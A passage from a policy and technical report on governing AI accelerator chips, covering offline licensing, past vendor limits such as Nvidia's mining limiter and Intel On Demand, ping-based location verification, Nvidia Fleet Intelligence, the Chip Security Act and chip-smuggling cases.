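or about 1 in 23,000. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and an attacker could retry, so this is only a rough guide. Petrie would also vary the timing of the checks between blocks, to make it harder for a single disturbance to catch them all. He is aiming mainly at covert projects with around a billion dollars that want to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and treats a state with open access to the chips as a harder case.

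The random numbers also mean that the chip doesn't need fuse bits to remember old licences. Petrie includes a variant that uses permanent memory, and estimates that daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits in each block. The firmware version would be limited to whatever spare bits an existing chip has.

The new design also has drawbacks. The chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry operators who keep their data centres cut off from outside networks. If someone destroyed every copy of the authorising keys, the chips would be permanently unusable, because nobody can change a public key that is part of the circuit. With firmware licensing, Nvidia could sign an update with a new key. Like any new circuit, the blocks would become widespread only as new chips replaced old ones.

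In 2024 Petrie expected that the same licences could work for both the firmware version and later hardware, so that regulators could start early and keep their approval process. The 2025 blocks, however, accept only a reply to a fresh random number, so owners could not store licences for them in advance. To ease the transition, a regulator could start with Petrie's 2024 alternative, in which each chip sends a random number whenever it boots, though owners would then need a reply after every restart.

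## Limits that vendors have already enforced on sold hardware

No one has prototyped Petrie's licensing firmware on an accelerator, but two vendors have sold processors with comparable limits. Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards in 2021 and 2022, and Intel kept some features of its server processors locked until the customer bought a signed licence.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

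Until 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to run computers that made enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Graphics cards were good at this work, and by early 2021 there were too few for both miners and gamers.

Nvidia put its first limiter in the RTX 3060, released on February 25, 2021. Wuebbling (2021) explained for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia also launched separate cards for miners, without display outputs. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that these sold for higher prices. Keeping gaming cards out of mining farms would also protect Nvidia from a surge of used cards when mining collapsed, as had happened in 2018.

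A driver alone could not enforce Nvidia's mining limit, because owners choose which driver to install. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) quotes a company spokesperson describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia published few details. The card accepted only firmware and drivers with Nvidia's signature, and the driver contained the code that recognised mining. From May 2021, new cards had firmware that also required a minimum driver version, to block older drivers that lacked the limit.

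*NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) lists which cards had each of the three versions of Nvidia's mining limiter. Nvidia never limited its most expensive model, the RTX 3090, because miners took longer to earn back its price.

| Limiter | Cards | Mining speed that users recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2021 | RTX 3060 | Full speed in some configurations, March 2021 |
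| Second, from May 2021 | Newly made RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; all RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | About 70% in August 2021, full speed in May 2022 |
| Third, 2022 | RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 | 90% in May 2022 |

### Fifteen months of workarounds

Nvidia itself broke the first limiter less than three weeks after the launch, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, with internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew it, but it had no expiry date and people could keep sharing copies. The damage was partial because some of the limiter's checks still worked and large mining farms mostly ran Linux, which the driver did not support.

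Outside programmers needed longer to defeat the second limiter. In August 2021 an update to the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of their normal speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu estimated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that an RTX 3060 Ti could make up to 41 million guesses a second with the update, compared with about 60 million on an unlimited card. The update worked with Nvidia's latest drivers. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% of a card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

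On May 7, 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it had removed the limit completely, The Cryptonomist reported. In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 million to about 109 million hashes a second. The software did not yet work on cards with the third version of the limiter, but by May 19 NiceHash had recovered 90% of their full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

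Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and a month later Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers.

The second limiter kept cards from mining at full speed for about 11 months, and by then mining had become much less attractive. Tom's Hardware calculated in May 2022 that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would need nearly a year to pay for itself. A temporary limit can be good enough if the restricted activity is losing value anyway. An 11-month limit would do less against AI training, because a leading chip remains useful for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI, which is more than four times as long.

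### Recognising a workload and gating all use

The limiter had to detect whether a program was mining Ethereum. Smith considered this an easy case because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random memory accesses, unlike games and most other computing. He had not seen the limiter slow any other work on the RTX 3060. But miners could keep changing their software until the limit no longer took full effect.

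AI training is harder to recognise because it resembles both running a finished model and some scientific computing. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. These results come from cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work.

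Even without disguise, 95% accuracy is too low for automatic blocking. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are forbidden training runs, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 950 forbidden jobs and 4,950 permitted ones, so the share of correct alerts would be

`950 ÷ (950 + 4,950) ≈ 16%`

An inspector could use such a list as a starting point. A chip that slowed down at every alert would mostly punish permitted work.

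Offline licensing avoids this problem by gating all use. The chip only has to check a signature, and the user's program doesn't affect the result. To evade the check, an owner has to defeat the chip or its firmware, which is harder than rewriting a program.

A licence check cannot separate good uses from bad ones. A licensed owner can run anything, so the regulator has to decide in advance whom to trust. Licensing alone is enough to make smuggled chips useless, but to enforce a cap on the size of training runs, the regulator would also have to ration the licences. Even then, it would be limiting an owner's total computing, whatever the owner used it for.

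### Signed mistakes and determined users

A gate would not have prevented the failure of March 2021. If Nvidia accidentally signed and released accelerator firmware without the licence check, chips would accept it just as the gaming cards accepted driver 470.05. One team's mistake could then undo the limit on every chip that had not yet moved to a later version. Nvidia could reduce the risk by signing internal builds with a key that sold chips don't accept.

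Miners also had a strong incentive to keep trying. In March 2021 Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 made around $5 a day in profit. Halving the hash rate would cut that by at least half, so a farm of 1,000 cards would lose at least $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Only one developer had to find a workaround, because everyone else could download it. A thousand locked H100s would be $34 million of idle hardware at the release price, so the reward for unlocking them would be much larger.

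In other respects the gaming cards are a poor comparison. Nvidia sold them to consumers around the world, nobody inspected mining farms, and owners had no legal duty to leave the limiter alone. NiceHash could advertise its unlock on Twitter, whereas a cloud company that bypassed a mandatory licence check would have to hide it from its own employees and from a regulator who could demand signed firmware reports. The mining limiter is weak evidence about the large American companies that own most AI computing power. It is better evidence about smugglers, who don't expect inspections either, although they would have fewer people working on a bypass than the miners did.

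### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand was closer to Petrie's design, because it used signed licences and did not have to recognise workloads. Intel unveiled it in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot, and later offered it on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server processors. These chips contain circuits that speed up encryption, compression, data movement and database queries, which Intel shipped switched off on some models. Customers could buy a one-time activation, at the factory or later, or pay per use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo. Intel never locked the processor's ordinary functions.

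For a customer who bought a feature later, Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes these steps:

1. The customer receives an authorisation code by email.
2. The customer reads the processor's unique number, for example through the BMC.
3. The customer enters both on Lenovo's website and downloads an activation key for that one processor.
4. The customer loads the key, again through the BMC if they like, and turns the server's power off and on.

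Software first stores a certificate in the permanent memory of an On Demand processor, and the processor then uses that certificate to verify the licence activation file (Linux kernel documentation, 2022). Because the hardware does this check, someone with full control of the operating system can deliver a licence but cannot forge one.

Much of Petrie's scheme already existed in a commercial product, which Intel (2022) specifies. Each licence has its own identifier and names one processor. The processor keeps a count of licences that only goes up, and it limits the number of failed attempts between power cycles. For pay-per-use customers, it records how many seconds each feature has run and how long the processor has been on. It can also sign a report of its licences and these usage records. Here too, the permanent memory allows only a limited number of updates, and the processor signals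 when it has used 50%, 75% and 90% of them.

However, the licence format has no expiry date and no allowance that runs out, so On Demand never tested a chip that stops working when its permission lapses, which is the feature that matters most for governance.

Intel does not appear to have published sales figures for On Demand, but the signs are poor. When the programme began, Byrne's *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* predicted that it would fade away because small buyers would not accept the administrative work and large ones did not need the upgrades. Intel archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025. It also removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* noted that Intel's newer Xeon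 6 processors don't have the feature. RAND's description of On Demand as commercially viable, which Ansari repeated in April 2026, now looks doubtful. According to TechRadar, Intel had also quickly dropped an earlier scheme that sold activation codes for extra cache on a single processor model.

The locks may have worked. In 2026, Killian was still hoping that someone would find a way to open them without paying, which suggests that nobody had done so publicly. But few people had a reason to try, since a customer who wanted the features could buy a fully enabled processor.

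The programme's end would have caused more trouble if its licences had expired. A one-time licence stays in the processor, although a customer who replaces the processor needs a working website to transfer it. Accelerators that needed their licences renewed would stop working once the issuing service closed, so a regulator would have to keep that service running for as long as the chips were in use.

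### Adding a limit after the sale

Neither Intel nor Nvidia took anything away from hardware that customers already owned. Intel sold processors with features switched off, and ServeTheHome explained at the launch that customers could choose to add features at the time of purchase. When Nvidia extended its limiter to card models that had launched without one, it labelled the new cards "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit would not apply "to cards already purchased". Smith thought the label was probably also legally necessary. AMD's fuses, which tie a processor to one vendor's boards, are closer to an after-sale limit.

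On Demand customers loaded their keys willingly because each one added a feature. H100 owners bought chips that run without a licence, so an update requiring one would only restrict what they already own.

Existing software is an even bigger obstacle. When a reader asked in the comments under Smith's article why miners could not keep using an old driver, Smith replied that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limit, which is why the release of 470.05 did so much damage. All the firmware that H100 owners already have is like 470.05 in that it has a genuine signature, contains no licence check and does not expire, so owners can avoid the check by not installing the update.

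The vendor can also remove a limit later. In October 2022 Nvidia ended the mining limiter with an ordinary driver update, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes did not mention it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that the update raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second when mining a smaller currency whose algorithm is nearly identical to Ethereum's. The limiter no longer had a purpose by then, so nobody was harmed. If Nvidia removed a licence check this way, a regulator could discover it from signed firmware reports, but only on chips whose owners still sent them. To block such an update in advance, the regulator would need chips that also require its own signature on new firmware, and the H100 requires only Nvidia's.

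## Verifying where chips are with Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

A location check only needs the chip to answer a message, so it demands much less of the hardware than a licence check, which restricts the owner's use of the chip. Location checks have also progressed further than licensing. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where their accelerators are, and Congress is close to making some form of monitoring a condition for exporting advanced AI chips.

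### How a round trip limits distance

GPS seems the obvious tool, but its signals are unreliable inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends timing the chip's answers instead. People call this delay-based or ping-based location verification, and a check has four steps:

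1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against that chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The message has to go there and back, and nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. So

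`greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 300 km = 150 km per millisecond of round trip`

Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which gives 100 km per millisecond.

Suppose a company buys accelerators for a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore challenges them. If the chips are really in Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 km from Singapore, they cannot answer in less than

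`2,600 ÷ 150 ≈ 17 milliseconds`

and over fibre they would need at least 26. A chip in Johor can answer in 2 or 3 milliseconds, which places it within 450 km of Singapore and rules out China. A cut-off for the whole of China has to be stricter than 17 milliseconds, though, because the island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. Thirteen milliseconds would do.

Whoever runs the landmarks has to assume a signal speed. The speed of light in a vacuum is the safe choice because no signal can travel faster, but it makes the circle so large that honest owners can fail the check. IAPS gives an example using real ping times between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, where a round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it cannot be in China. At vacuum speed the limit is 1,400 km, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the owner in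 Tokyo has not proved that the chip is outside China. Brass and Aarne tried other real ping times and thought this might happen in more than half of cases. In the Tokyo example, a landmark in Tokyo itself would fix the problem.

The time the chip takes to produce its signature also adds to the measured delay. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the circle's radius would grow by 3,000 km, which would make the Singapore check useless. Firmware designed to sign quickly would probably help. Random network delays are less of a problem because they only add time, so a landmark can send many challenges and keep the fastest answer.

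A fast answer shows that the chip is inside the circle, but not where. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap. IAPS estimates the resulting precision at 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and on how many landmarks are nearby. A slow answer is weak evidence of distance, because internet traffic can take indirect routes. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

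### Relays, copied keys and silence

An owner who has moved chips to China can't hide the move by putting a relay computer in Johor to receive the landmark's challenges, because only the chip can sign them. The relay has to forward each challenge to Guangzhou and wait for the signature, so the answer still takes at least 17 milliseconds.

Adding delay does not help fake a chip's location either. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which researchers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km by delaying its replies, with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. That worked against systems that estimate a position, but if the regulator only accepts answers below a time limit, a delayed answer fails.

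An owner can shorten the delay by leasing dark fibre, unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. At that range a direct line adds only about a millisecond, so a chip in Kaliningrad could pass for one in Gdansk. No cable can reduce the delay between Guangzhou and Singapore below 17 milliseconds. The method is therefore strong over long distances but weak near a border. This weakness matters for northern Vietnam, for example, but much less for Malaysia or the Gulf states.

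Someone who extracted a chip's private key could move the chip anywhere and still pass the check. For example, a cheap computer in Johor could hold the key and sign each challenge immediately while the chip ran in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need it to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, including some whose owners were trying to pass them off as other chips.

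The landmarks can also fail, because they are ordinary servers that someone could hack. Brass and Aarne cite earlier simulation-style research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent location by about 700 km.

A smuggler can most easily evade a challenge by keeping the chip from answering, but a chip may also fail to answer because it has broken, is waiting in a warehouse, or is in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method gives little information until somebody installs and connects the chip, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping.

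Like a missing BMC report, a chip's silence is more informative when many others are silent too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a customer with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. A regulator could reasonably ignore 45 chips that stopped answering, but somebody should visit the site if 5,000 did.

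### Tests and cost estimates

Location checks work on hardware already in service. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of generalist software engineers spent a few weeks in 2025 building a ping-based check for an H100 from off-the-shelf software, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The foundation, a think tank that supports the bill, concludes that Nvidia chips already abroad could in principle be located the same way. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google tracks the location of the AI chips it designs and uses in its own data centres.

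Published error figures are scarce. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that timed replies from a rented GPU and checked the timings against its true location and 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. They could not rule out the other two, as one would expect from a method that works by excluding places. One of the 169 computers used for the measurements reported an impossibly fast reply for its registered position, almost certainly because that position was recorded wrongly. A regulator would need to verify the coordinates of its landmark computers carefully, because one wrong entry can produce a false alarm or a false pass.

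This was a single cooperative site. An adversarial test of the method would put chips in one country, have a skilled team try to make them appear to be in another, and count how often the team succeeded.

Cost estimates have risen since 2024 but are still low. IAPS expected the system to need several dozen landmarks at most and to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald also put the firmware work below $1 million, but estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that range as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The upper figure would buy about 370 H100s.

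Physical inspections are the main alternative to pings. Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the options in September 2026 and found that these were the two best ways to verify a chip's location. Pings were more cost-effective, and the researchers recommend a ping system with a small number of inspections on top. The combination makes sense because inspectors can visit only a few sites a year, but they would notice a missing chip even if someone were answering its pings with a copied key.

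Avellar and Grunewald also propose a cheaper form of inspection. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the matching chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to get one back in time. The disruption would be small because data centres already swap out failed accelerators. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

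### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was building software for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their accelerators. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

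The customer installs a small open-source program, or agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as power use, temperature and utilisation and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but it cannot change any settings. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, emphasises that Nvidia cannot use the software to disable a chip, and also writes that the software can pinpoint each GPU. Delay measurements cannot locate a GPU that precisely, so any such detail probably comes from the customer's own description of its sites.

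TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists three supported accelerator generations: Hopper, which includes the H100, and its successors, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get signed attestation through the service. For an H100, Nvidia therefore relies on reports from the agent, which runs on a machine that the customer controls. A customer could alter the open-source agent to list chips that are elsewhere, much as it could fake the inventory from a BMC. The H100 can sign a challenge, as the 2025 prototype showed, so Nvidia could close part of this gap with better software.

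Participation was voluntary at first, and Jacobs doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, it announced that it would also require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the software. These companies would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they had and where, and Nvidia would check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

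This is Nvidia's condition of sale, not a law. Nvidia has given no timetable and has not explained how it will establish location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to that customer, which would hurt a neocloud badly because its business depends on getting the next generation of chips.

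Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, around 1% of the roughly 10 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The chips most likely to go missing are the least likely to have the agent installed. How much the system helps against smuggling depends on whether Nvidia compares enrolled chips with its sales records. If the company sold a neocloud 20,000 accelerators and 12,000 appeared in the system, Nvidia could ask about the other 8,000 before shipping more.

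### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a legal requirement since May 2025. That month, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters about a plan to track chips after sale and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, then introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate, and Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House with Foster's support. The bills include the plan's tracking provision but not its block on unlicensed chips.

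The bill's wording has become looser at each stage. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms that implement location verification. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", extended the deadline to a year, and listed acceptable methods.

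| Version | Deadline | Requirement before export |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification; no method named |
| Draft replacement, July 2025 | One year | Chips "secured by" such mechanisms; methods include site audits, company certifications and pings |
| Defence-bill amendment, August 2025 | One year | Chips "secured by" a mechanism that "permits" location verification |
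| Defence package, December 2026 | Set by the final text | A location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism |

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" means the security mechanism no longer has to be on the chip. An inspection regime can secure a chip that has no tracking function. This gives the industry flexibility and makes old chips easier to cover, but a rule that accepts a company's certificate relies on that company's honesty.

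All these versions apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. H100s already abroad would therefore come under the law only when an owner next sold or moved them legally. The August amendment (US House of Representatives, 2025) also requires companies with export licences to notify the government if they learn that chips have been diverted.

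The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the bill's methods as site inspections, sworn company declarations, and systems that rely on signals from the chip itself. MIT Technology Review judged the signal systems the hardest to evade.

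Foster has disputed the industry's objection. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The company's later announcement makes his account more believable, since a firm that requires customers to use a location tool evidently thinks the tool works.

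The trade associations wanted validation at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the Act, called this a Catch-22 because only deployment can provide that validation. This is a fair point, but the H100 prototype and a test at one site are weak evidence for a system that could cause an honest exporter to lose its licence. A mandate that began with a few high-risk destinations would produce the missing data at less risk.

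By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Interest had grown because of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the required leaders to agree to the measures, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the final package. They have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

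Eastland describes the surviving requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. If that phrase is in the final law, the Commerce Department could accept Fleet Intelligence as it stands, even for H100s whose inventories are unsigned, or it could require signed answers to timed challenges. The law's effectiveness will therefore depend on the rules the department writes.

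As the CAIS Action Fund points out, the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). If a check showed that 5,000 accelerators had reached China, the government could prosecute the seller and refuse future licences, but the chips would keep running.

Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it could run. This would revive the second half of his 2025 plan and is close to Petrie's offline licensing. His party takes control of the House on January 3, which should help. Like Petrie's scheme, the bill would be hard to apply to chips already in service, because owners can decline the update.

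### The dispute over backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained tracking or positioning functions. Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a weaker accelerator, in China. Nvidia responded in English and Chinese with a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It also urged American lawmakers to drop proposals for such functions, which it called "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

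Nvidia's argument is strong against a kill switch, because one stolen credential could shut down every customer's chips. A regulator's power switch in every BMC would carry the same risk.

This objection is much weaker against a location check. The landmark sends the chip a number, and the chip returns a signature using a key and signing function it already has for other purposes. The exchange reveals that a particular chip is running and roughly where, but nothing about the data on it. Transformer notes that neither the method nor the Act requires a backdoor or a kill switch, and supporters add that accelerators already send their operators temperature and power readings. IAPS describes the check as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, since an owner who refuses to answer reveals nothing.

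The remaining risk comes from the software around the check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location features could make chips less secure, and existing monitoring software has already had security problems. In October 2026, Lava, the firm whose scan found exposed BMCs, disclosed a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool separate from Fleet Intelligence. The flaw let outsiders crash the monitoring without a password. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reported that Lava also found more than 2,000 internet addresses where the tool showed anyone who asked which GPUs were installed and their unique identifiers. The operators had left the tool open to the internet when it belonged on a private network. A compulsory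 agent would put similar software on many more machines, although one that only sends data out, as Fleet Intelligence does, gives attackers less to target.

Technical assurances cannot settle whether foreign buyers trust the location check. A foreign government may accept that the check cannot disable anything today and still worry about what a later firmware update might add, because only Nvidia can sign the firmware and Nvidia is subject to American law. Critics of the Act fear that such buyers will turn to Huawei. Huawei's chips still lag well behind Nvidia's, so most customers outside China would probably accept a location check for now.

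Nvidia opposed tracking built into hardware in 2025, and it now requires neoclouds to install software themselves, so its position has changed less than it might appear. But for a customer that must install the software to keep buying chips, it differs little in practice from built-in tracking.

### What a location check would have caught

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Supermicro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. A broker has since pleaded guilty in a New York case over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA.

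The indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, explains in detail how the group deceived inspectors. The real servers had already gone to China. Before inspectors arrived, the group allegedly filled the site with non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and copied serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

If a landmark had challenged every chip weekly at a site meant to hold 500 servers with eight accelerators each, the replicas could not have responded, because they had copied labels but not the chips' keys. The real chips would have either not responded or responded too slowly from China. Normal failures would account for about 18 missing chips a year out of 4,000, so the regulator would have known something was wrong without sending anyone. To hide the diversion, the group would have had to extract thousands of keys, which is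 far harder than printing labels.

The operator could still have delayed detection by claiming that the servers were waiting for power or network connections, which often takes months. A regulator would need to set a deadline for the first answer and inspect the site if the deadline passed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors also ask for a signed response from a powered-on chip during the visit. An H100 can already provide one, and this check would have exposed the replicas immediately.

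A location check would not have stopped the first shipment, since the chips would have reached China before a response was due. But the $2.5 billion worth of servers presumably went in many shipments, and an alarm after the first few might have stopped the rest if it had gone to someone outside the scheme. If Supermicro had run the landmarks, a senior insider might have been able to suppress the result, so a regulator would do better to have the chip designer or an independent auditor receive the responses.

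In a similar case, US authorities arrested a man on October 1, 2026, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Timing a chip's responses is well suited to detecting this kind of diversion, because both countries are far from China and close to good landmark sites.

Nvidia and outside researchers disagree about how many chips such checks would find. Nvidia has said that the diversion exposed in recent court cases amounts to less than half of one percent, and that it is tiny compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up indictments and investigative reporting and finds evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.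 Epoch AI's figure is the better guide because court cases count only smugglers who were caught. Epoch AI expects the true total to be higher.

In October, Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 accelerators at internet addresses registered in China, but cautioned that the hardware could be elsewhere, with a proxy routing its traffic through China. If the chips were outside China, a signed reply to a ping from a nearby landmark could have shown this and cleared the owner, but no ping could have proved that they were inside.

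A Chinese company can also rent accelerators that really are in Malaysia. The chips would pass every location check, and the customer would get the same computing power. The Commerce Department has started to restrict this kind of remote access under rules that took effect on November 19, 2026. To enforce these rules, a regulator has to know who is using the chips and for what.

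## Proving what a server has run with confidential computing

Regulators also need evidence of what rented accelerators compute, which location checks cannot provide. Confidential computing is the best source of this evidence in servers already sold. It runs work in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and the hardware attests to the software loaded there.

Chip makers developed confidential computing for cloud customers. Encryption already protected data on disks and networks, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that data in use stayed exposed in memory. Confidential computing was therefore designed from the start to treat the server's operator as a possible attacker, unlike boot checks and drive encryption. However, it mainly protects against software attacks, and a server's owner can also open the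 case and attack the hardware.

### Protected virtual machines and their reports

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. The program that manages virtual machines, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this for chosen virtual machines. The processor encrypts their memory with keys that stay inside the chip and stops the hypervisor from reassigning that memory.

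When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents to produce a launch measurement. The virtual machine can then request a signed report containing this measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. Unlike a TPM quote, which covers the host's start-up, this report covers one virtual machine and leaves out most of the operator's software, which the virtual machine does not have to trust.

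The encryption also prevents the accelerator from accessing the virtual machine's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two solutions. With a bounce buffer, the virtual machine places encrypted data in ordinary memory, and the accelerator copies it and decrypts it internally. Newer hardware can instead give the accelerator direct access over an encrypted link, but the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support this. In August 2025, Nvidia's (2025) release notes still listed a bounce buffer for a single B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100.

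A remote check is ordinary attestation with two kinds of signer:

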